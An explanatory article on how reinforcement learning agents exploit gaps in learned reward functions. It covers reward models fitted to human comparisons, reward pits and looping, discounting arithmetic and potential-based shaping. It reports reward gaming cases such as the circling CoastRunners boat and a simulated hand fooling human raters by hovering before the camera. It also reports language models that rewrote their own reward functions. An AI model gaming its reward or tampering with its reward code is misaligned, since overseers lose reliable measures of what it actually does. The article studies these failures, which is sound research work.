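# How reinforcement learning agents exploit gaps in a learned reward function

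## What a learned reward function is and what counts as a gap in it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward. Most other tasks have no score, so designers often use a learned reward function, or reward model, which is usually a neural network fitted to human judgements or demonstrations. The agent then learns to maximise the network's output. A network fitted to a limited number of judgements will be wrong somewhere, and an agent that searches hard for high reward tends to find behaviour that the network scores too highly. It then scores well while doing something nobody asked for. In the most persistent cases, it collects the same mistaken reward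 repeatedly and never reaches the goal.

### States, actions and return

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a simulated world small enough to illustrate the basic terms. A cleaning robot moves about a floor of 5 × 5 cells, four of which hold dirt and one a disposal bin. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here means what each cell contains, where the robot stands, and whether it is carrying dirt. The robot has six *actions*: four move it one cell, "vacuum" picks up a unit of dirt (or drops it, if the robot is on the bin), and "cover" lays a rug over the dirt in the current cell. It can carry one unit at a time. Its *policy* is the rule that turns each state into an action, and training changes this rule. An *episode* is one run, here 40 steps, and a *trajectory* is the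 record of what happened in it.

The quantity the agent maximises is the *return*, the sum of rewards over the episode, with later rewards usually discounted:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Osei sets it to 0.95, so a point that arrives ten steps later is worth 0.60 of a point now, and one that arrives a hundred steps later is worth almost nothing. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues used 0.99 for agents that play video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), so a point a hundred steps away is still worth 0.37 of a point now.

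In Osei's world, the *true reward* expresses what the designers want by counting the units of dirt that reach the bin. The agent never receives this reward. It trains instead on a sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty, and it earns a point each time the count goes up by one. The agent can hide dirt from the sensor with a rug in a single action, while removing the dirt requires a walk to the bin. Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that only covered dirt ended with an average sensor count of 24.0 and delivered nothing. The policy that carried dirt to the bin delivered 3.6 units on average, but its sensor count was almost the same, at 23.9. Osei then trained an agent for 500 episodes on the sensor reward, with a small bonus for heading in a useful direction. It ended up covering two patches of dirt and delivering none. This result comes from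 one agent on one layout, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

The sensor rule in this example is hand-written, and anyone can see the fault by reading it. A learned reward function has the same role in training, but its faults are harder to see because they are in the weights of a network.

### Why designers learn the reward

A hand-written reward can fail even when the task can be described in one sentence. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block, and the arm learned to flip the block upside down instead of stacking it. A fuller reward would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the blocks to line up, and omitting either condition leaves another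 gap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives scrambling an egg as a harder case, because the reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings and it is not clear how to express "scrambled" in those terms.

Demonstrations are one way around this. A person performs the task, and the program either copies the behaviour or uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from it. But people cannot demonstrate every task, especially for a robot with many joints and a body very different from their own, and a program that only imitates will not do much better than the person it imitates. A person could instead watch the agent and reward it directly, but deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is more than anyone can supervise.

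Christiano and colleagues scaled up an approach in which people judge a small sample of the agent's behaviour, a network is trained to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward everywhere else. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which no one had a reward function ready, from 900 judgements collected in under an hour.

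Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, base reward modeling on the assumptions that judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour for many tasks, and that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough. The backflips are decent evidence that judging can be easier than doing. The second assumption is weaker, because an average error that would be harmless in an ordinary prediction task may be harmful once an agent is searching for the worst errors.

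### From comparisons to a reward function

The agent first acts under its current policy. A program cuts short clips from its trajectories and shows them to a person in pairs. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to judge a pair. They could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them. The program stores the answer as a pair of numbers μ, which is (1, 0) if the person preferred the first clip, (0, 1) if they preferred the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. It discards pairs that the person could not compare. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

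The next step fits the network, and here the trick is to treat reward as a hidden quantity that explains the choices. Write r̂ for the learned reward function and R̂(A) for the sum of its outputs over all the steps of clip A. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores, gives the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

P(A over B) = exp R̂(A) / [exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B)]

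The prediction depends only on the difference between the two sums. If they are equal, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 0.5. If A leads by 1, the probability is 0.73, and if A leads by 3, it is 0.95. Elo ratings in chess similarly convert a difference in points into a chance of winning.

Training then changes the network's weights so that the recorded choices become more probable. It does so by lowering the cross-entropy loss, which adds up the following over all labelled pairs:

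loss = − Σ [μ₁ log P(A over B) + μ₂ log P(B over A)]

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.73 that the person prefers clip A to clip B. If the person chose A, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the person chose B, it adds 1.31 and leads to a correspondingly larger correction to the weights, which raises B's summed reward and lowers A's. If the person called it a tie, the pair adds at least 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and exactly that when the two summed rewards are equal.

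People also sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that one answer in ten is random, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. Ibarz and colleagues make the same assumption so that the network does not fit mistaken labels too closely.

The formula doesn't determine the zero point of the reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every step raises both clips' totals by the same amount, because the clips are equally long, so no prediction changes. Christiano and colleagues therefore shift and rescale the network's outputs to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation before passing them to the agent. The formula also assumes the annotator doesn't care when something good happens within a clip, although the agent that later trains on r̂ may discount later rewards.

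The rest is ordinary reinforcement learning, with r̂ in place of the game score. As the policy improves, it reaches new states, the annotator judges clips from those states, and the program refits the network. Human judgements collected this way on the agent's current behaviour are called *online feedback*. A reward model is *frozen* if it receives no more of them while the agent trains. Ibarz and colleagues used at most 6,800 labels in a run of 50 million steps, so for more than 99% of the agent's behaviour, the network extrapolated the reward from clips of other behaviour.

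### Gaps that pay once and gaps that pay again

A *gap* is a set of states or outputs that the learned reward function r̂ scores much higher than the true reward does. The two rewards need a common scale before anyone can compare them, because r̂ has no natural zero and, in practice, no fixed unit. To compare them, Ibarz and colleagues summed the learned reward and the game score over stretches of 25 and of 1,000 steps and plotted one against the other. If the points fall on a straight line, the two rewards differ only in zero point and unit. Stretches in which the agent collects reward from a gap lie off the line, on the side where the learned reward is too high.

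The game score in such an experiment is only a stand-in for the true reward, and sometimes a questionable one. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the human annotator marked down clips in which the character died, but the game's score has no penalty for death, so part of the mismatch came from different definitions of the task.

In Osei's world, the size of the gap can be counted. The robot earns one sensor point and no true point for each unit of dirt it covers. The same is true of each unit it picks up and still holds when the episode ends, since the cell now looks clean. Osei shows that in any episode the points gained from the sensor equal the deliveries plus these two kinds of false credit. The false credit is limited to four points, because there are four patches of dirt and covering a patch earns a point only once. After that, the robot can gain no more points this way, even though the floor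 is still dirty.

If the robot could also remove rugs, it could cover and uncover the same patch repeatedly. With a reward of one point for each covering and no penalty for uncovering, it would earn a point every two steps. Before discounting, that is 20 points in a 40-step episode, compared with four for a robot that clears the whole floor. In a 400-step episode, the loop would earn 200 points, while clearing the floor would still earn four.

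A gap of this sort is a *reward pit* if the agent can collect from it repeatedly and so earns more reward by staying than by finishing the task. Ibarz and colleagues found that human annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and that these labels produced "reward pits" that "trap the agent into repetitive and fruitless behaviors". Christiano and colleagues describe a similar outcome in the game Pong when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

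However, repetition alone does not make a loop a pit. The backflipping robot also lands, crouches and flips again for as long as the simulation runs, and its trainers wanted that. A loop is a pit only if the true reward for staying in it is poor, so someone has to know or estimate the true reward before calling it one.

A gap does harm only if the agent finds it and the learned reward stays wrong for long enough to shape the policy. When Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on frozen reward models, agents in three of the nine games found gaps and their game scores collapsed. With online feedback, annotators could mark the behaviour down once it became frequent.

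### Gaming and tampering

Leike and colleagues call it reward hacking when an agent gets more reward than its designers intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward. They divide the cases by where the loophole is. In *reward gaming*, the agent exploits a reward function that gives a high score to some unwanted behaviour, without changing the function. In *reward tampering*, the agent interferes with the process that computes or delivers the reward, for example by corrupting the feedback that trains the reward model, the observations the model receives, the code that implements it or the memory register that holds the result. The robot that lays a rug over dirt is gaming its sensor, but it would be tampering if it reprogrammed the sensor's counter.

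The distinction matters because the repairs are different. In principle, a more accurate reward model removes opportunities for gaming, though Leike and colleagues concede that whether this works in practice may be the greatest weakness of their approach. Greater accuracy doesn't stop an agent from bypassing the model. To prevent that, designers have to secure the software, the hardware and the feedback channel.

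Some cases are hard to classify as either gaming or tampering. In an experiment from the same 2017 project as the backflips, a simulated hand that had to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the person watching thought it had a grip. This could count as tampering, because Leike and colleagues list both observations and feedback among the things an agent can tamper with. But gaming is the better label, because the hand only moved about in the scene, as its task allowed, and the camera, the labelling software and the network all worked as built. Krakovna and colleagues likewise treat the case as a reward model gone wrong through inaccurate human feedback. The repair also fits this label. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, reports that the experimenters added visual cues that let people judge depth. Krakovna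 and colleagues do classify as tampering the case of a traffic system that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach. The system raises its reward by changing the preferences it is supposed to serve, and they see no clear line in such a system between satisfying users and influencing them.

In 2018 tampering was mostly a theoretical worry. Leike and colleagues called the existing examples somewhat contrived. One was the game *Super Mario World*, in which a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game and so, in theory, write in a higher score. In 2024 Denison and colleagues demonstrated tampering more directly. They trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to exploit, and some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions, which no one had trained them to do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic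 General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports a rate below one per cent in tasks held out from training and notes that further training against gaming did not eliminate the behaviour. It also cautions that the series of tasks was artificial and may have no natural counterpart.

Researchers currently use the broader terms loosely. Krakovna and colleagues define *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they include tampering under the term. Dharna and colleagues treat "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms, covering both flawed rewards and environments with bugs that let an agent skip the challenge. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), a paper on research agents that call software tools, also equates the two terms but keeps tampering separate. *Defining and Characterizing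 Reward Gaming*, a formal treatment, uses "reward gaming" in its title and "reward hacking" in its text.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) observe in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that some researchers use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation, including by a finished model. They study finished models, which may face a flawed test without receiving any reward signal. "Reward gaming" is a less ambiguous term for the narrower case of an agent that is still learning from a reward function.

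### Wrong behaviour under a right reward, and welcome surprises

An agent can also behave badly when nothing is wrong with its reward. Leike and colleagues call this the *reward-result gap*. It is the difference between the reward model and the reward function the agent appears to be maximising, as perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer it from the agent's behaviour. The gap can arise because rewards are too rare for the agent to learn from, training stalls, the agent explores too little, or conditions change after training.

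Osei's repaired robot shows a mild form of this. Osei subtracted two points for each covering and for any dirt still in the robot's grip at the end of an episode. Under the counting rule above, and ignoring the direction bonus, an episode's reward then equals deliveries minus false credits, and the best policy is to actually clean. After 800 episodes the robot covered nothing. It delivered two units, held a third when time ran out and never picked up the fourth, which Osei attributes to an inefficient route. The robot might have done better with more or better training, but not with a more accurate reward.

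The bin stood in the same cell in every training episode, so a robot could do well by learning to carry dirt to that cell, wherever the bin was. If the bin were moved, such a robot would keep delivering dirt to the old cell, because the reward in training did not distinguish between that goal and the right one. Osei makes no claim about how the trained robot would perform on a new layout.

A designer can start to identify the kind of failure by checking the learned reward. If it is high while the true reward is low, the fault is in the reward model or in the judgements used to train it. If the learned reward is also low, the agent has failed to maximise it. Ibarz and colleagues consider much the same causes when an agent plays a game badly, and they add mislabelled clips and annotators whose idea of the task differs from the game's objective.

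Strange behaviour that earns a high score can also be a success. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program trained partly by reinforcement learning, played the now-famous move 37 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move was a shoulder hit on the fifth line, but players learn to make shoulder hits only on the third or fourth. David Silver, who led the project, recalled that some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. Dharna and colleagues compare the move to the play of the poker program Libratus, which sometimes bet around 10,000 dollars into a pot of one or two hundred. Professionals had associated such bets with bad players but have since partly adopted them.

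To an observer in the middle of the game, these moves looked no more sensible than flipping a Lego block. Krakovna and colleagues place move 37 and the flipped block on one spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell such solutions apart. In Go and poker, people can judge the moves by the result of the game, because the designers wanted the agent to win. Designers who learn a reward do so because they have no such result to check, so a person has to look at the odd behaviour and decide whether it is what the designers wanted.

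## When collecting reward in a loop pays more than finishing the task

An agent in a reward pit can collect a small reward over and over, or go for a larger one that ends the episode. Which option is worth more depends on the size of the two rewards, the time each takes to earn, and the discount factor. The loop can be the better choice for an agent that looks either only a few steps ahead or very far ahead.

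### Comparing a loop with a goal

Suppose a loop yields a reward r once every k steps, and the agent can stay in it for ever. The goal yields a single reward G after T steps, and the episode then ends. Count a reward that arrives after n steps at γⁿ times its size. (The formula for the return given earlier has one factor of γ fewer, but that changes both options by the same proportion.)

The goal is then worth Gγᵀ. The loop is worth

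V = rγᵏ + rγ²ᵏ + rγ³ᵏ + …

After one lap the agent has collected r and has the same endless series in front of it again, so V = γᵏ(r + V). Solving for V gives

V = rγᵏ / (1 − γᵏ)

and the loop is worth more than the goal when

rγᵏ / (1 − γᵏ) > Gγᵀ

Take a loop that pays 1 point every 5 steps and a goal that pays 10 points after 20 steps. In the time it takes to reach the goal, the agent could collect only four points from the loop, so the goal looks like the obvious choice. After discounting, it often isn't:

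| Discount factor | Loop, no time limit | Loop, 50-step episode | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.44 | 1.43 | 1.22 |
| 0.95 | 3.42 | 3.16 | 3.58 |
| 0.99 | 19.4 | 7.7 | 8.2 |

Without a time limit, the loop is worth more than the goal at discount factors of 0.90 and 0.99, but less at 0.95. At 0.90, the goal keeps only 12% of its value because it is 20 steps away, while the loop's first point is 5 steps away and keeps 59%. At 0.99, the goal keeps 82% of its value, but the agent collects it only once. The goal is never worth more than 10 points, whereas the loop's value grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

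In this example, the goal is worth more than the loop only if the discount factor is between about 0.925 and 0.960. If the goal reward were 9 points instead of 10, the loop would be worth more at every discount factor. A designer could make the goal worth more at a discount factor of 0.99 by raising its reward to 24 points, but at 0.999 the reward would have to exceed 203 points.

The agent also gains nothing by running a few laps before leaving for the goal, as long as the goal is still 20 steps away after each lap. The value of such a plan is a weighted average of the loop's value and the goal's, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. If the loop is worth more at the start, the best policy is never to leave, which is why an agent in a reward pit doesn't finish the task even late.

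A time limit can make the goal worth more than the loop. In a 50-step episode the agent has time for ten laps, which at a discount factor of 0.99 are worth slightly less than the goal. In a 55-step episode, an eleventh lap would make the loop worth more again. At a discount factor of 0.90 a time limit hardly matters, because nearly all of the loop's value comes from the first few laps. Even if the episode ended after 20 steps, just long enough to reach the goal, four laps would be worth 1.27 points and the goal 1.22.

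A time limit also gives the agent a reason to both circle the loop and finish the task. With 50 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent could run six laps and then reach the goal just as time runs out. That plan is worth 11.1 points, more than either the loop or the goal alone. But the agent can follow this plan only if it can tell how much time is left. If the state contains no clock, a fixed policy makes the same choice from the same position at step 30 as at step 1, so apart from random moves, the agent either stays out of the loop or never leaves it.

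Adding a positive constant to the reward of every step has the same effect with k = 1, even without an obvious circuit, because the agent earns that constant anywhere, for as long as the episode lasts.

### Hand-written rewards that led to loops

The best-known loops come from rewards that people wrote by hand. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes training an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

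The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally. The loop earned more even before discounting, so giving future rewards more weight would not have made finishing the race the better choice.

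An earlier case arose from rewards added to help the agent learn. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had an agent learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that starts with random actions may take a very long time to reach such a goal even once, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. Wiewiora's encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping* (2017) traces the idea to animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner, for example, taught a rat to push a lever by first rewarding any movement towards it.

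In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives an example with four places in a row and a goal beyond the last. Each step between places costs 1 point, reaching the goal pays 100, and there is no discounting. If the agent also gets a bonus of 3 points for each step between places toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back costs 1, so each round trip earns 1 point. Going straight to the goal from the first place earns 106 points. An agent that moves back and forth passes that total after a little over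 200 steps and can keep earning more.

In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues trained agents on a similar problem. The agent started in one corner of a 20 × 20 grid and was rewarded only for reaching the opposite corner. They then added a bonus of 1 point for every move to the right or down, since those moves lead towards the goal. Each episode ended at the goal or after 10,000 steps. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent with the bonus discovered a loop and reached the goal less and less often as training went on.

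With their discount factor of 0.99, stepping away from the goal and back forever is worth about 50 points. Even an agent right next to the goal would get more reward by turning back, unless reaching the goal was worth nearly that much. The 10,000-step limit makes almost no difference at this discount factor.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turns the CoastRunners problem into a boat race on a small grid. The agent steers a boat around a track and earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. It loses 1 point every step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The designers want the boat to complete laps as fast as possible. They measure this with a *performance function* that the agent never sees, which is the total clockwise motion around the track minus the total counter-clockwise motion.

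The boat can also earn points by repeatedly stepping off a single arrow tile and back onto it. Each repetition loses 2 points and earns 3, so 50 repetitions bring in 50 points over an episode. Sailing around the track as intended earns the same, so laps have no reward advantage over the loop. Leike, Martic and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each of 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to move back and forth instead of completing the race, probably because random exploration finds a two-move pattern much more easily than a full lap.

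Leike, Martic and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem unfair to judge an agent by a measure it can't observe, since the agent has no way to know that going back and forth isn't an equally good way to race. They answer that designers of real systems will also leave out things they care about, and that the test shows what such an omission looks like. They also distinguish a faulty reward from problems such as a change in the environment. An agent earns more reward by learning to cope with a changed environment, but it has no such incentive to correct a faulty reward. Better training therefore can't be expected to remove the loop, and the bicycle-like agent in the 20 × 20 grid reached the goal less often the longer it trained.

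### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

The boat-race reward pays for moving forward and takes nothing back when the boat reverses. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to give bonuses for progress without this fault, and traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that did not have the right form. Their method is called *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be high near the goal and low far from it. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus F:

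F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, the bonus is the change in potential, so the bonuses around any loop add up to zero. In the same way, a walker who returns to the starting point has gone down exactly as far as up, whatever the route.

In Klassen's row of four places, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now brings an extra penalty of 3. Going forward and back therefore loses 2 points overall, as it did without the bonus, so the agent has no reason to keep going back and forth.

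With discounting, the cancellation takes a little more care. Suppose the agent starts in state s₀ and reaches state sₙ after n steps. The discounted sum of its bonuses is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the agent has gone around a closed loop, then sₙ = s₀ and the sum is (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s₀). That is zero without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that starts at a potential of 3, steps forward to 6 and comes back receives 2.4 and then −3.3, which makes −0.57 after discounting.

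This remainder does not make looping any better or worse than leaving. If the agent loops forever, γⁿ shrinks towards zero and its bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which is −3 here. If it goes to a goal with zero potential, its bonuses also add up to −3. The same holds for any other policy, so shaping changes the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, and optimal and nearly optimal policies remain so.

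The guarantee depends on how the episode ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the bonus for reaching a high-potential state is subtracted on the agent's next step. If the episode ends first, the agent keeps the bonus, which can change which policy is best. The potential must therefore be zero in every terminal state, including the state where a time limit ends the episode. A designer who forgets the time limit may reward the agent for waiting in a high-potential state until time runs out.

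Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based bonuses are the only kind guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged when designers know nothing about how the environment works or what its reward is. Other bonuses may still be harmless in a particular task. When Harutyunyan and colleagues tested one on a cart that had to balance a pole for as long as possible, it did less damage than in the grid, because an agent stuck in a rewarding cycle may be doing exactly what the task requires.

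One limitation of this method is that potential-based bonuses cancel around every closed loop, including loops that designers want. If the potential in the boat race depended only on the boat's position, a full lap would earn no more bonus than moving away and coming back, so only the ordinary reward could encourage laps. The designer could avoid this by adding the boat's progress to the state. Ng and colleagues did something similar in a grid where the agent had to visit numbered flags in order. They included the flags already collected in the state, so returning to the same cell with one more flag did not count as a closed loop.

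The method also does not guarantee that an agent will learn quickly or find the best policy. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for common algorithms that store a value for each action in each state, shaping has the same effect as adding the potentials to the agent's initial value estimates. A poor potential is therefore equivalent to poor initial estimates and can slow learning.

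Even an ideal potential can fail in practice. In a 25 × 25 grid, Müller and Kudenko set each state's potential to the return that the best policy would earn from there. Agents whose initial estimates were all −1 or all 1 still had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps, while agents that started from zero learned quickly. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a comparison of shaping methods on a humanoid robot, found that the potential-based form sped up learning only marginally but was much less sensitive to the scale of the bonuses. That fits the theory, since multiplying every potential by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, while multiplying an ordinary bonus by ten may make a harmless loop earn more reward than finishing the task.

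### Why a learned reward lacks this protection

Potential-based shaping keeps the bonuses that designers add from distorting a reward that is already correct. A learned reward function usually has no correct reward underneath it. The network's output r̂ is the only reward the agent receives, so any mistake in the network becomes part of what the agent maximises.

Suppose that r̂ and the true reward R are on the same scale, and write r̂ = R + E, where E is the network's error on each step. If E had the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with a potential of zero wherever an episode ends, it would not change the best policy, however large it was. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this result, due to Ng and colleagues, by describing the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the best policies, which also includes multiplying the whole reward by a positive number. The fitting procedure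 does not confine the network's errors to this set. In particular, it does not constrain their sum around a loop.

If the learned reward's errors around a loop add up to a positive number, the agent can collect that surplus on every lap. In the earlier example, the goal gives 10 points after 20 steps, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the true reward in the loop is zero but the network scores each step there 0.1 too high, the error per step is only 1% of the reward for the goal. The loop is then worth 9.9 points and the goal 8.2, so the best policy under r̂ is to stay in the loop. An error of this size would matter much less if the agent met it once on the way to the goal. A person who compared a clip of the loop with a clip of real progress could help correct the error, but there may be no clip of the loop until the agent has found it.

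If designers forced the network to produce only potential-based rewards, the learned reward could not distinguish good behaviour from bad. With r̂ = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), every policy would earn a return of −Φ(s₀) from the same starting state, so an agent that did the task perfectly would score no better than one that did nothing. A useful learned reward must therefore contain a part that does not cancel, and the network can learn that part incorrectly.

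Adding potential-based shaping to a faulty learned reward doesn't correct it, because this kind of shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward. If that policy is to circle in a lagoon collecting reward, it will still be the best policy after shaping, and the agent may learn it sooner.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to turn arbitrary bonuses into potential-based ones automatically. While the agent learns the task, it also learns a second set of values from the bonus with its sign reversed, and uses those changing values as the potential. In the 20 × 20 grid, the bonus that had trapped the first agent now helped the agent learn faster than it did with no bonus. But they also show that once the second set of values has settled, the converted bonus equals the original one on average, and it is difficult to see how such a bonus could leave the best policy unchanged if the original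 contained a profitable loop. Even if the conversion works, it needs a correct reward for reaching the goal, which the designers supplied in this grid.

Designers can use learning more safely when they have a reliable signal of success. In a race, for example, they could reward the agent for crossing the finish line and train a network only to supply the potential. Müller and Kudenko mention several projects that derive potentials from demonstrations. Mistakes in the potential could then slow training, but they would not make a loop the best policy. This approach does not work for a task like the backflip, where human judgement is the only evidence of success.

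Researchers saw early on that learned rewards might have this weakness. In its post on CoastRunners, OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. That seems plausible, since anyone watching could see that it wasn't racing. But OpenAI also warned that a neural network used to extrapolate rewards could produce "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no reasonable goal. Leike, Martic and colleagues expected the problem to disappear if a learned reward matched their hidden performance function, but noted that an agent could still exploit small errors in the learned reward where feedback was scarce.

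Human feedback can recreate the fault in the bicycle reward. The annotators whose labels led to reward pits in Atari games favoured clips of an agent heading in one direction. A short clip may show the agent setting off but not coming back. If people consistently favour the outward trip and rarely see the return or mark it down, the network can learn to reward half of a circle without penalising the other half.

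## How a constant offset and the end of the episode create loops

A learned reward that scores every step slightly too high can create a loop, even if it ranks every pair of clips correctly. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal this error, but the error can determine whether the agent finishes its task, stays in the episode as long as possible or ends the episode on purpose.

### An offset that comparisons cannot detect

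The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two clips' summed rewards, so when the clips are equally long, adding a constant c to every step's reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the loss. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) shows that even an infinite set of comparisons covering every possible pair of clips would leave c undetermined. The value of c then depends on incidental things, such as the network's starting weights.

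The offset is harmless if all episodes have the same length, because every policy then collects c the same number of times. It matters if the agent's behaviour affects when the episode ends. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid in which the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to take the shortest route. Adding an offset of 2 changes the reward for each step to +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever, even though the predicted preferences are the same.

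The agent earns nothing after an episode ends, so ending it is like receiving a reward of zero on every later step. To decide whether to stay, the agent has to compare the learned reward with zero. The annotators only compared some steps with others, so their answers contain no information about where zero should be.

### Finishing, loitering and failing

Suppose an agent can do one of three things. It can finish the task in 20 steps and earn 2 points, loiter until a time limit at 200 steps and earn nothing, or fail at step 5, which ends the episode and also earns nothing. There is no discounting. An offset of c adds 20c, 200c and 5c to these totals:

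| Offset per step | Finish | Loiter | Fail | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Finish |
| +0.05 | 3 | 10 | 0.25 | Loiter |
| −0.05 | 1 | −10 | −0.25 | Finish |
| −0.2 | −2 | −40 | −1 | Fail |

With an offset of −0.2, every option loses points, and the agent loses the fewest by failing as early as it can. This tendency to end the episode by any available means is an *early-exit bias*. The opposite tendency, to prolong the episode, is called *survival bias*.

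Finishing is best only if the offset c is between about −0.133 and +0.011. The upper limit is closer to zero because loitering lasts 180 steps longer than finishing, while failing ends the episode only 15 steps sooner than finishing. With a time limit of 2,000 steps, the upper limit would drop to about 0.001, and with no time limit, any positive offset would make loitering better than finishing. Since the true reward for loitering is zero, the whole safe part of the environment would then be a reward pit.

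### Rewards from a discriminator

The same fault occurs in adversarial imitation learning, which learns from demonstrations instead of comparisons. A network called the *discriminator* takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the expert and not the agent. The agent gets more reward for actions with a higher D, and training alternates between the discriminator and the agent's policy network. The best-known version is Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016.

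Designers have to choose a formula that turns D into a reward. Three common ones, with natural logarithms, give these values:

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three formulas rise with D, so they all give a higher reward to whichever of two actions looks more like the expert's. But −log(1 − D) is always positive and log D is always negative, so the designer's choice between these two sets the sign of the reward, whatever the demonstrations contain. If the agent copied the expert perfectly, the discriminator could do no better than guess, and D would be 0.5. Each extra step would then add 0.69 to the agent's total reward under the first formula and subtract 0.69 under the second.

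*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates survival bias with an environment of three states. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. The agent can also step back from the second state to the first. Suppose it does this once before going to the goal. The best possible discriminator gives D = 0.5 for the step from the first state to the second, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. With the always-positive reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route has a discounted return of 1.78 and the route with the detour has 2.44. The detour has the higher return because the agent receives the reward for the first step twice, although the step back itself gives no reward.

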